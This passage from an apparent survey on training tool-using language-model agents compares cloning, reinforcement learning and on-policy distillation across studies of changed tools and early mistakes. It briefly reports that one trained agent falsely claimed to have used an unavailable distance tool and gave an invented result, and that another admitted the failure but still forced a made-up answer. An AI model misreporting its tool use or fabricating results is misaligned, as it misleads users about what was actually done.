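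Demonstrations produced about three-quarters of the improvement in fixing numerical errors, even though the student had only copied Claude's runs and had not been started from its own mistakes. Claude's runs probably included similar errors followed by corrections.

Cloning didn't make tool calls more reliable. The agent made 0.43 errors per step before training, 0.42 after cloning and 0.39 after reinforcement learning. The cloned agent made far more errors in total because it worked for much longer, but it also recovered from more of them before writing the document.

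The cloned agent still finished fewer tasks than the untrained agent, which tended to give up early and submit superficial work. After cloning, 8.2 percent of runs reached the 100-step limit. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 3.6 percent and raised completion above the untrained level, mainly while cutting the number of computation steps. It may have taught the agent when to stop, much as practice taught T1 when to abandon a bad download site.

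Pan and colleagues also ran the comparison that was missing for WebAgent-R1. They trained another student on demonstrations for all 4,000 tasks, including the 1,000 that the main agent had practised on. This student scored 45.5, almost the same as the one trained on 3,000 demonstrations, while the agent that practised scored 51.0. The extra tasks therefore can't explain the gain from reinforcement learning. However, the two methods still used different amounts of computation, because the agent made four attempts at each practice task instead of copying one demonstration.

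## Tool-calling agents when the tools change

In the computer-use studies, agents had to recover from their own or other agents' mistakes. An agent that has made no mistakes can still end up in a situation its training never covered if, for example, a company renames a function in its online service or takes the service down. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how a cloned agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning cope with such changes.

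### One model trained in two ways

Both agents started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools, which look up coordinates, phone numbers, districts and ticket prices. The researchers replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random strings so the agents can't answer from memory. Some questions need several calls. For example, to locate a place from its phone number, an agent must look up the name, then use it to get the coordinates. The 880 test tasks involve different places from the 6,050 training tasks.

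The researchers built the demonstrations by sampling valid chains of tool calls and having a language model turn them into natural text, so every call in them succeeds. The other agent trained with GRPO, making eight attempts at each question. It received a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the correct format. During training, the environment returned a short error code whenever this agent made an invalid call.

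This is a more direct comparison than most, because the GRPO agent apparently didn't clone demonstrations first. The two methods used similar amounts of computation, and both agents trained until their scores levelled off. But cloning used a learning rate 30 times higher, which may have changed more of the original model's behaviour.

### Scores at four levels

Lv and colleagues group their tests into four levels: perception (understanding the question and the tools), interaction (responding to what the tools return), reasoning (following changed rules and planning the calls) and internalisation (applying what the agent learned in another field, or recognising that a task is impossible). The table gives the average result where they changed several tools one at a time.

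| Level | Change | Cloned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original tools | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Perception | Question reworded or made vaguer | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Perception | Question buried in irrelevant text | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Perception | Keyword in the call format changed | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| Perception | Tool renamed with synonyms | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Perception | Tool name replaced by a random code | 65.2% | 86.0% |
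| Perception | Familiar name given a different function | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Interaction | Reply in a different format | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| Interaction | Empty reply | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Interaction | Error message | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| Interaction | Error message with a corrected value | 57.6% | 83.8% |
| Interaction | Error message naming a replacement tool | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Reasoning | Discount rule changed | 72.7% | 92.4% |
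| Reasoning | Shortcut tool added | 81.0% | 90.2% |
| Reasoning | Order of the tools reversed | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Internalisation | Same tasks moved to a medical setting | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The GRPO agent started 9.1 points ahead, so it is more useful to compare how many points each agent lost. Both coped well with changes to the format of calls or replies and with the added shortcut tool. With empty replies, the cloned agent lost 27 points and the GRPO agent lost 29. When the order in which the tools depend on each other was reversed, they lost 43 and 48 points, respectively.

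The cloned agent relied much more on familiar names and rules. In one run, the tool's description gave a new discount factor of 0.1, and the agent correctly wrote that the original price was 18.8 divided by 0.1. It then answered 94 instead of 188, as if the factor were 0.2.

The GRPO agent, which practiced in a live environment, handled changed tools better than the cloned agent but handled irrelevant text in the question worse. The irrelevant text lowered its score by 30 points, compared with 7 for the cloned agent. With 880 questions, a difference this large isn't due to which questions were chosen, though another training run might give different results.

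Lv and colleagues report that robustness declines as training continues, but their detailed scores only partly support this. When a familiar tool name was given a different function, the cloned agent kept 53 percent of its normal accuracy after 200 training steps and 61 percent after 800. The GRPO agent's share fell from 89 percent after 40 steps to 75 percent after 280.

### An error message and an empty reply

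At the fourth level, the researchers also made some tasks impossible. In one case, the agent had to find the distance between two points, but the distance tool returned a message that it wasn't available, and no other tool could calculate it. The cloned agent claimed to have used the tool and gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The GRPO agent acknowledged that the tool wasn't available, then answered with an assumed distance of 10,000 metres. In another run, the GRPO agent correctly said that it couldn't calculate the distance.

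The cloned agent refused to answer only 0.2 percent of the tasks with a fatal error, while the untrained model refused 12.2 percent. Lv and colleagues also describe the GRPO agent's refusals as limited, but they show the rate only in a chart.

An empty reply is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent asks for a place's coordinates and gets back an empty string. The call was valid and nothing indicates a fault. In this test, a spare tool could have supplied the coordinates. If the agent goes on to calculate a distance without them, it has to invent a location, and its final answer may look normal.

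Lv and colleagues conclude that the cloned agent treats an error as if it were a normal result, while the GRPO agent recognises the error but forces an answer anyway. They don't count how often each happens, and some of their transcripts don't fit this contrast neatly. When the distance tool returned an error saying it now required `mode=3`, the cloned agent mentioned the error but made up an explanation of what mode 3 meant and looked up an irrelevant phone number. The GRPO agent repeated the call with the new value.

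The scores support the first half of the conclusion better than the transcripts do. The cloned agent scored about 55 percent whether the tool returned nothing or an error, and only 57 percent when the error named a replacement. The GRPO agent's score rose from 62.5 to 67.7 to 89.1 percent as the reply became more informative. Adding a spare tool alone barely affected either agent.

Cloning seems to have removed the original model's ability to abandon a failing tool. Lv and colleagues score how readily an agent does this, from 0 to 1. When the error message included a replacement, the original model averaged 0.90, the GRPO agent 0.99 and the cloned agent 0.21. When the message contained no advice, the averages were 0.57, 0.37 and 0.08, so GRPO weakened the ability too.

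This is likely because, in every demonstration, the next step of the plan was correct because the previous call had worked, so the cloned agent could learn to continue without checking the reply. The GRPO agent lost reward if it ignored the errors that its own bad calls produced. But every training question had an answer, so refusing could never earn more than guessing. That would explain why the GRPO agent invents a distance even after acknowledging that it can't calculate one.

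The researchers repeated the main tests with a commercial mapping service in place of the distance tool and retrained both agents. They found the same pattern, so the artificial replies in the original tests don't explain it.

### Failure without a first mistake

In these failures, the unfamiliar state comes from the environment rather than from a mistake by the agent, and an expert making the same call would reach it too. In the six-turn bug fix, the equivalent would be a test command that no longer exists. A single bad response to that state can ruin even a short task, so errors don't need to compound. The questions in this study needed fewer than three calls on average.

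Cloning makes $\varepsilon$, the error rate in the expert's states, small for the original tools, but $\varepsilon$ can be large once the tools change. DAgger in the original environment wouldn't fix this, because the student never sees the new tools there, whatever mistakes it makes. This is the poor generalisation listed among the rival explanations.

The two problems can still occur together. If the agent invents a location, it enters the agent's history, and every later call may build on it. Lv and colleagues argue that disturbances compound in this way, but they don't report success by the number of steps left after the disturbance, which would show how much of the loss comes from later steps.

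### Adding disturbances to the demonstrations

If the cloned agent fails because its demonstrations contain no disturbances, a developer can add some. Lv and colleagues do this for 30 percent of the demonstrations, in three ways:

- After a call, they insert an unexpected reply, such as a notice that a value is out of date, followed by the correct response.
- They insert an error that no available tool can get around, followed by a refusal to answer.
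- They reword the names and descriptions of the tools.

The student then learns from these demonstrations by ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the original environment and the share of impossible tasks the agent refused.

| Demonstrations | Familiar name, different function | Replacement tool named | Medical setting | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
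| Ordinary | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| All three disturbances | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |
| Unexpected replies only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |

Lv and colleagues describe the third column as the test with reversed tool order, but its baseline figures match their detailed results for the medical setting. The 45.3 percent loss is also larger than any loss they report elsewhere for the three tools in the replacement test, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

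Training on each disturbance mostly fixes the failure that resembles it. The agent trained on all three usually carried on when an error named a replacement, so it hadn't just learned to refuse whenever it saw an error.

If the percentages refer to the ordinary cloned agent's 82.3 percent, the repaired agent scores about 79 percent on the familiar-name test, compared with 64 percent for the GRPO agent with the same tool. In the medical setting, it scores about 74 percent, compared with the GRPO agent's 88. So an agent that never acted in the environment during training can beat one that trained by acting in it, at least on changes that its demonstrations prepared it for.

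The training prepared the student for fairly specific disturbances, though. Lv and colleagues generated them without using the exact variations in the test, but both sets include redirections to other tools, outdated values and fatal errors. It is less clear how the student would handle a kind of disturbance that was not in its training.

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, used a similar repair on a larger scale, with more than 50,000 demonstrations in which tools fail and GPT-5 supplies the recovery. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way recovered from 89.7 percent of failures, compared with 32.8 percent for one trained only on successful runs. But it also looked up similar failures in a library of more than 55 examples as it worked, and without the library its rate fell to 61.4 percent. The rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 79.8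 to 48.6 percent without the library, slightly below the 49.2 percent for the version trained only on successful runs. Training on recoveries alone therefore helped the Gemma model considerably but did not help the Llama model. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, which may have favoured agents trained on its recoveries.

### Showing the student what not to do

Ordinary demonstrations show the student what the expert did, but not which plausible alternatives were wrong. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, add these alternatives without running the environment:

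1. The student first clones the expert trajectories. A frozen copy of this student serves as a reference.
2. At a state from an expert trajectory, the current student proposes four possible actions.
3. The method discards invalid proposals and any that amount to the expert's action. Of the rest, it keeps the one the student considers most probable.
4. Training raises the probability of the expert's action relative to the wrong one, while continuing to clone the expert.
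5. The updated student proposes new wrong actions, and the cycle repeats.

The comparison uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for learning from pairs of better and worse outputs. With $a^+$ for the expert's action, $a^-$ for the wrong one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right)$$

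Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference and is smaller for longer actions. At the start, the student equals the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the student comes to prefer the expert's action more strongly than the reference does.

Chen and Yuille also rewrite the trajectories. Some versions rename the tools or change the call format, and others insert a mistake before an expert action. In one example, the expert has a customer's number and looks up the order. In the rewritten history, the agent first calls a product-search tool by mistake and gets no results. The correct next action is still to look up the order, so the student learns to take it after an error. This resembles DAgger, but the method makes up the mistake and the tool's reply instead of collecting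 them from a student's run.

They tested the method on StableToolBench, a collection of tool-calling tasks, and on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer over a long conversation. The table gives results for Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

| Training | StableToolBench, 2B | StableToolBench, 9B | τ-bench retail, 2B | τ-bench retail, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
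| Cloning | 57.1% | 78.5% | 18.0% | 21.7% |
| Cloning with rewritten trajectories | 83.4% | 92.2% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| GRPO | 85.0% | 88.6% | 32.1% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 94.1% | 35.2% | 41.4% |

On StableToolBench, the rewritten trajectories account for most of the improvement over cloning. On τ-bench, they add only 2.1 points for the larger model, while contrasting correct actions with wrong ones adds another 17.6. Agentic-DPO's final 1.4-point lead over GRPO is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the two methods are effectively tied. A GRPO training step took 13.6 times as long as a cloning step, while an Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long.

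The τ-bench result doesn't fit the compounding-error explanation well. Agentic-DPO trains only in states that the expert reached, except for the invented mistakes. Cloning the rewritten trajectories also exposed the student to those mistakes, but this helped little. Agentic-DPO seems to have matched GRPO mainly by training the student to avoid its own likely mistakes. However, Chen and Yuille used published retail trajectories for training and published retail tasks for testing, without explaining how they kept the two apart. Any overlap could have inflated the scores, though the other methods used the same trajectories.

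Recovery examples mattered more when the tools changed. Without them, the 2-billion-parameter student's accuracy on altered versions of StableToolBench fell from 85.5 to 78.5 percent, while its score on the original fell by less than 2 points. On seven kinds of change that the rewrites didn't include, the full method scored 86.9 percent, compared with 52.3 percent for plain cloning.

### Whether the agent has to practise live

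These repairs suggest that an agent can learn to handle changed tools without live interaction if the developer can anticipate the changes. Studies of reasoning tasks also suggest that supervised fine-tuning can generalise with suitable training data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces the popular claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises to a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, and notes that the experiments behind it used very different conditions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent weakness of fine-tuning to training on one fixed prompt. With varied prompts and written-out reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), fine-tuning generalised about as well as reinforcement learning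 when both used the same number of sampled solutions.

Live practice doesn't automatically prepare an agent for failing tools either, because tools have to fail during practice. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made tools in the practice environment time out, return wrong data or stop working, so the agent had to retry, switch tools or give up. On 402 retail tasks, these failures cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent's success rate from 64.3 to 20.1 percent. Reinforcement learning with such failures raised it to 26.4 percent, a gain of 6.3 points with a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 12 if the results were independent. Giving the untrained agent notes on alternative tools and past recoveries raised the rate from 20.1 to 36.9 percent, and combining the notes with training raised it to 40.8 percent.

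The agent had these notes during training too, because its unaided attempts rarely included enough successful recoveries to learn from. Chen and colleagues chose not to reward the agent for giving up on impossible tasks, in case it learned to give up too early. The 99.6 percent refusal rate after fine-tuning suggests that demonstrating when to refuse avoids that problem.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning after cloning improved recovery from failed commands, but recovery remained the agent's weakest skill and might need dedicated data. The main argument for live practice is that a model's mistakes change as it learns, so errors prepared in advance go out of date. For this reason, *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) generates error examples during training. Agentic-DPO partly does this by refreshing the student's wrong actions, but its training never includes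 the results of those actions. Chen and Yuille accept that tasks requiring exploration far beyond the expert's trajectories may still need a live environment.

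## Distillation on the student's own runs: where long tasks go wrong

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch of states because the teacher scores the student's own runs. This should fix cloning's failures if unfamiliar states are their only cause. In 2026 several teams tried it on household, science and shopping tasks of up to 30 turns. It usually beat cloning, but the student and teacher tended to disagree more as runs went on, and one team found that a version of it barely corrected the most damaging mistakes.

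### The loss over a whole run

For an agent, the loss adds up the divergence between student and teacher over every turn of the student's run:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_e(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Training treats the states in these runs as fixed data. The loss therefore penalizes an action the teacher would have been unlikely to take, but adds no penalty for where that action leads. Suppose the student opens the wrong product page on turn 3 and then spends ten turns on it. The wrong click and each later turn add their own penalties, but the loss doesn't attribute the later ones to the click. Thinking Machines also tried counting the penalties on future tokens and saw no improvement, though they were training models for maths and chat, where this matters less.

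*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* introduced the method with a setting $\lambda$, the fraction of the training text that the student writes itself. At 0 the student learns from a fixed set of texts, and at 1 it learns only from its own. The students had all gone through supervised fine-tuning first, so they wrote well enough for the teacher's scores to be useful. They wrote summaries, translations and solutions to maths problems. Thinking Machines later used the method to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 60 to 70 percent on competition maths in about 150 training steps, and estimated that cloning would need 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score. In all of these tasks the student writes a single answer, whereas an agent's mistake also changes what it sees next.

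### Disagreement that grows along the run

In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled seven Qwen students on ALFWorld's simulated household chores. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the two smallest Qwen3 students' divergence from the teacher rose during training, and their success rate dropped to almost zero. Larger students learned, but their divergence, summed over a run, was around 1,000 at the start of training and still about 60 at the end. It also grew from turn to turn within a run.

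Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found a similar pattern using the teacher's perplexity on the student's tokens:

$$\text{PPL}_t = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{j=1}^{m_t} \log \pi_e(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the teacher would have given a typical token a probability of one half. Perplexity rose as the run went on, and it fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200.

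Both teams think that the student's early mistakes lead it into states unfamiliar to the teacher, where the teacher's scores become unreliable, but neither team's measurement establishes this. If the student searches the same empty drawer for the fourth time, a good teacher should give that action a low score, so low scores alone don't show that the teacher is unreliable. Later turns may also be harder to predict for any agent, so the student's runs again need to be compared with the teacher's own runs at the same turn. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the student is failing to imitate the teacher or the teacher is scoring unfamiliar states unreliably, and they call both cases error accumulation.

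Researchers could test the teacher's reliability by letting it take over late in a run and checking whether it finishes the task. Claude finished the task in most of the bug-fixing takeovers, so a strong teacher often chooses good actions even after a weaker student has been working for a while.

### Starting with short runs

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to limit how many turns the student takes early in training. At training step $n$ the limit is

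$$k = k_{\text{start}} + \lfloor n/\eta \rfloor$$

With the usual settings, $k_{\text{start}} = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, the student begins with one turn, gains another every two steps, and reaches the full 30 turns at step 58. In the forward version, the student starts the task and stops after $k$ turns, whether or not it has finished. In the backward version, the researchers replay a successful run by the teacher up to its last $k$ turns, and the student continues from there. The student trains only on its own turns.

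The table gives success rates on familiar ALFWorld households for two Qwen2.5 students. Their teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld with GRPO, scored 85.7 percent.

| Training | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Cloning | 32.1% | 54.3% |
| Plain distillation | 65.7% | 75.4% |
| Short runs first, forward | 81.4% | 82.1% |
| Short runs first, backward | 77.9% | 86.4% |

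The scores are consistent with a test set of 140 tasks. With that many tasks, and if the results were independent, the smaller student's gain of 15.7 points over plain distillation would have a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 26 points. The two versions begin at opposite ends of the task but did about equally well, so the benefit may come simply from starting with short runs. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, which didn't collapse under plain distillation, the best schedule added only 1.9 points on average across three benchmarks.

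### Mixing in the teacher's turns

Li, Zheng and colleagues keep the runs at full length but let the teacher take some of the turns. Their method, Guided-OPD, works like this:

1. Before each turn, a weighted coin decides who acts. The teacher acts with probability $\beta$ and the student with probability $1-\beta$.
2. On the student's turns, training uses the reverse divergence in the loss above, which lowers the probability of actions the teacher dislikes.
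3. On the teacher's turns, training uses the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_e \| \pi_\theta)$, which raises the probability of what the teacher did, much as cloning does.
4. Over the first 80 percent of training, $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve. The student acts alone for the rest.

The coin toss is the same as in the DAgger experiment on bug fixing, but there the teacher's share never fell to zero.

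Guided-OPD raised the average success rate across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop from 11.3 to 15.0 percent for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, from 16.1 to 19.9 percent for one with 1.7 billion, and from 21.1 to 25.4 percent for one with 4 billion. Li, Zheng and colleagues didn't compare it with cloning.

Keeping $\beta$ fixed removed the gain. When the teacher took 25, 50 or 75 percent of the turns throughout, the 1.7-billion-parameter student succeeded in 16.1, 15.6 and 14.8 percent of tasks, no better than after plain distillation. Its partial-credit scores did improve, most with the largest teacher share. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a student whose runs always include teacher turns gets good at the intermediate steps but doesn't learn to finish a task alone.

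The shape of the decline in $\beta$ mattered as much as the method itself, though. A cosine decline gave 19.9 percent, a linear one 17.0 and an exponential one 15.8. If the main benefit came from keeping runs in states the teacher knows, it's odd that the linear and exponential declines, which were also gradual, helped so little.

### Choosing which turns to supervise

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-OPD*, leave the student in control of the run and change how much each turn counts:

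1. If the environment reports an outright failure, such as a malformed action, the turn gets a weight of 1.
2. For any other turn, the teacher reads the history, the student's response and the result, and chooses between no correction, weak correction and strong correction, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.
3. The method multiplies this weight by the teacher's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any token at each position, averaged over the response.
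4. It then rescales the weights so that the total loss stays about as large as in plain distillation.

A turn that needs weak correction, judged by a teacher with a confidence of 0.8, therefore gets a weight of 0.4 before rescaling.

They distilled two Qwen3 students from two teachers. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate in unfamiliar ALFWorld households rose from 61.9 percent with plain distillation to 70.1 percent, a gain of 11 tasks out of 134. Doubling the number of runs in plain distillation, to match the extra work the teacher does in judging turns, gave 64.9 percent. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the same student scored 73.9 percent, slightly below the 74.9 percent from plain distillation. Gains on question answering were under a point, and one of the two students got slightly worse.

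The confidence weights, which discount turns on which the teacher was unsure, offer a rough test of whether unreliable teachers are the problem. They brought no consistent benefit. Adding them to the correction labels lowered success in unfamiliar households for three of the four student-teacher pairs. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller total loss, and rescaling the loss did raise all four scores, but the full method still beat the labels alone for only two pairs.

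### The same student in three studies

All three teams distilled Qwen3-1.7B on ALFWorld, with very different results. The table gives the teacher's own success rate in brackets.

| Study | Teacher | Plain distillation | Short runs first, forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30B (39.6%) | 0.3% | 24.1% |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | 30B (43.6%) | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8B (61.4%) | 60.0% | 64.3% |
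| Zhou and colleagues | 32B (57.1%) | 58.6% | 57.1% |

Thirty-turn tasks don't by themselves make plain distillation collapse. In Zhou and colleagues' study, it brought the student about level with either teacher. The set-ups clearly differed in other ways too, since the untrained student scored 8.1 percent in Li, Zheng and colleagues' study and 25.7 percent in Zhou and colleagues' study.

The advantage over cloning is just as uncertain. Cloning left Zhou and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter student at 25.0 percent, no better than before training. By default they trained every method for one pass with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is low for learning from demonstrations, so the student had probably barely begun to imitate them. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, distillation added at most 1.4 points to a better-cloned student, and it beat cloning only narrowly in the bug-fixing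 comparison.

### Finding the turn where a run goes wrong

Divergence and perplexity show that student and teacher disagree, but not whether the disagreement matters. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, measured mistakes by their effect on the task. ALFWorld comes with a planning program, the oracle, that can see the whole household and work out the shortest way to finish. Write $\ell(s)$ for the number of turns the shortest route takes from the true state $s$ of the household, with $\ell(s) = \infty$ if no route exists. A pivotal mistake is an action after which

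$$\ell(s_{t+1}) > \ell(s_t)$$

If the task is to heat an egg and the agent picks up a tomato, it has to put the tomato down before it can get the egg, so the route gets longer. Looking around the room again wastes a turn but leaves the route as it was, so it doesn't count.

The team ran Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters on 140 tasks each, with a limit of 30 turns. The models failed 262 of the 420 attempts. Of those failures, 155 (59 percent) contained a pivotal mistake, and the share ranged from half for the 30-billion model to 65 percent for the 8-billion model. The first pivotal mistake came early, at a median of turn 8 to 12 depending on the model, and the agents then used another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering.

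In the other 41 percent of failures, the agent never moved further from its goal but still didn't reach it. Compounding error is a poor explanation for those runs, because they contain no mistake of this kind to compound. He and colleagues report the share of runs with a pivotal mistake only for failures. If many successful runs contain pivotal mistakes too, making one would be a weaker sign that a run will fail.

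### Replaying failures with a turn corrected

The replays are more informative because they change one thing and let the same model continue. He and colleagues took the 72 runs in which the 8-billion-parameter model failed after a pivotal mistake and replayed each one four to eight times under several conditions.

| Change to the run | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 3.8–13.0% |
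| Model chooses again at the pivotal turn | 6.9% | 2.4–12.2% |
| Oracle's action at a random later turn | 17.2% | 8.3–27.5% |
| Oracle's action at the pivotal turn | 59.0% | 48.3–69.8% |
| Mistake kept, oracle's actions on the next two turns | 58.3% | 47.6–69.1% |
| Mistake kept, oracle's actions on the next three turns | 62.2% | 51.4–72.9% |

Correcting a single early action raised success by about 51 percentage points across the 72 runs. That is about 37 more successes, equal to a third of this model's 111 failures. The experiment applies the repair test from the theory section to a reasonable number of runs.

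The late correction is an important control because any action from an oracle that sees the whole household might help. It helped far less than correcting the pivotal turn. He and colleagues picked the control turn at random from those without a pivotal mistake, and report the result for the 51 runs where it came after the first pivotal mistake. They left out earlier turns because a correction there could also prevent the mistake, so they give no figure for a random turn anywhere in the run. Late corrections also leave less time to finish, but correcting the pivotal turn led to success in 57 to 63 percent of runs whether that turn came early, in the middle or late.

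The control is less suitable for judging the guided recoveries, which used two oracle actions instead of one. Giving two consecutive oracle actions much later in the run would have been a fairer comparison, and would also have tested whether the damage grows. If help works equally well ten turns after the mistake, the agent has been stuck, but its situation has not been getting worse.

The oracle can also see inside closed cupboards, so its action may reveal where the egg is as well as undo the mistake. An agent relying on its own observations couldn't always have done both. Later tests suggest the oracle's extra information isn't the whole explanation, since a trained student recovered from most of the same mistakes without the oracle.

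Letting the model choose again at the pivotal turn didn't improve success. The mistake was almost always one the model makes consistently, rather than a chance slip. The median probability it gave the wrong action was 0.999. Once past that point, it could finish the task more often than not.

These replays are good evidence that early mistakes cause many failures on ALFWorld, and that the agent often fails to repair mistakes it could fix in a couple of turns. In the terms of DAgger's bound, $u$ is small for many of these mistakes, so training on recovery could help. The replays are weaker evidence about cloning, because the models had not trained on ALFWorld demonstrations. He and colleagues also point out that the agents saw only their last five turns, so some of the wandering after a mistake may happen because the agents could no longer see what they had already tried.

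### What plain distillation leaves unrepaired

He and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter model by distillation for 120 steps. The teacher was a copy of the same model with extra guidance in its prompt, so the experiment tested distillation without a stronger teacher model. The overall failure rate fell from 79 to 56 percent. Failures without a pivotal mistake fell from 28 to 6 percent of tasks, while failures after one fell only from 51 to 49 percent.

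The second pair of figures covers partly different sets of tasks. The distilled model solved about three in ten of the 72 tasks it had originally lost after a pivotal mistake and still failed the rest. But it must also have made pivotal mistakes on roughly 19 or more other tasks. On some of these, it may previously have made no progress and now got far enough to make such a mistake.

Distillation did suppress the original mistakes. Their median probability fell from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. But the oracle's action stayed below 1 percent at every pivotal turn, so the model had mostly swapped one wrong action for another. Like GRPO, the method can only reinforce actions that the student already takes sometimes. If the student gives the right action $a^*$ a probability $p(a^*)$, and training weights each sampled action by $w$, the expected push towards $a^*$ is

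$$g(a^*) = p(a^*)\left(w(a^*) - \mathbb{E}_p[w]\right)$$

When $p(a^*)$ is tiny, so is the push, however good the action. DAgger avoids this problem because the expert supplies the action.

### Training on the pivotal turns

PivotOPD combines this feature of DAgger with distillation and reinforcement learning:

1. The student attempts each task eight times, and each attempt earns a reward as in GRPO.
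2. A teacher model reads each finished attempt with its outcome, picks up to five turns that may have gone wrong and names a better action for each. A turn counts as pivotal if the student did something else.
3. To prevent the mistake, a frozen copy of the student reads the better action as a hint and rescores what the student wrote. Training moves the student towards the hinted copy's preferences.
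4. To teach recovery, the teacher names the next action from the state after the mistake. The hinted copy writes a response that leads to this action, and the student trains on the response without seeing the hint.
5. On ALFWorld, the previous step repeats for a second turn.

The method doesn't use the oracle, but in 77.8 percent of failed runs, the teacher picked at least one turn within one turn of the first pivotal mistake the oracle identified. The same number of random picks would have come that close in about 31 percent of those runs.

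| Success rate | ALFWorld, 1.7B | ALFWorld, 8B | WebShop, 1.7B | WebShop, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.4% | 21.3% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| Plain self-distillation | 12.4% | 46.7% | 10.1% | 18.2% |
| GRPO | 42.7% | 35.3% | 57.0% | 75.0% |
| Best of 13 rival methods | 68.2% | 90.8% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| PivotOPD | 73.7% | 93.0% | 76.6% | 81.9% |

The large lead over plain distillation comes partly from the reward, which plain distillation doesn't use. None of the rivals is ordinary cloning.

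To test recovery directly, He and colleagues started 8-billion-parameter students from the 72 states that followed the original mistakes. The untrained model finished the task 8 percent of the time, the distilled model 20 percent, a student trained only to prevent mistakes 46 percent, and a student trained with the full method, which also teaches recovery, 73 percent.

Recovery training made much less difference to ordinary test scores. With the 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, prevention alone reached 72.5 percent and the full method reached 73.7. In the prevention-only variant, He and colleagues had given prevention a larger weight to make it a stronger comparison. Most of the benefit on this benchmark seems to come from fewer first mistakes, since an agent that seldom makes the mistake has little need to recover from it. On WebShop, recovery training mattered more and raised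 the best validation score by 21.5 points.

Giving the same hints at random turns lowered success on ALFWorld from 73.7 to 62.6 percent. This second control on timing shows where teaching works best, but not why the original runs failed.

He and colleagues also applied the method to bug fixing. A Nemotron-3.5 student improved by 3.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, equivalent to 16 of the 500 tasks, closing about a third of the gap to its teacher. Plain distillation from the same teacher added 0.2 points. A 3.2-point difference between two single runs of the benchmark could easily be chance, though averaging three runs per task narrows the uncertainty. The result also has little to do with early mistakes, because the teacher examined only the last action of one failed attempt per task to keep the cost down on these long runs, and the student had no recovery turns to train on.

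## Does success fall with task length as compounding error predicts?

Replaying failed household runs showed that one early mistake can make an attempt fail, but those runs lasted at most 30 turns. If mistakes compound in general, this should affect how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. However, success would fall with length even if no mistake made another more likely.

### Steps that fail independently

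If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and one failed step ruins the task, a task of $T$ steps succeeds with probability $p^T$. With $p = 0.99$, that is 90.4 percent for 10 steps, 60.5 percent for 50 and 36.6 percent for 100.

Writers often call this compounding error too, but it isn't covariate shift, in which $p$ itself falls after a mistake. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for that case. Let $q$ be the chance of a mistake when every earlier step was right, and suppose each earlier mistake adds $c$ to the chance at every later step. The average chance of a mistake at step $t$ is then about

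$$q_t \approx q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

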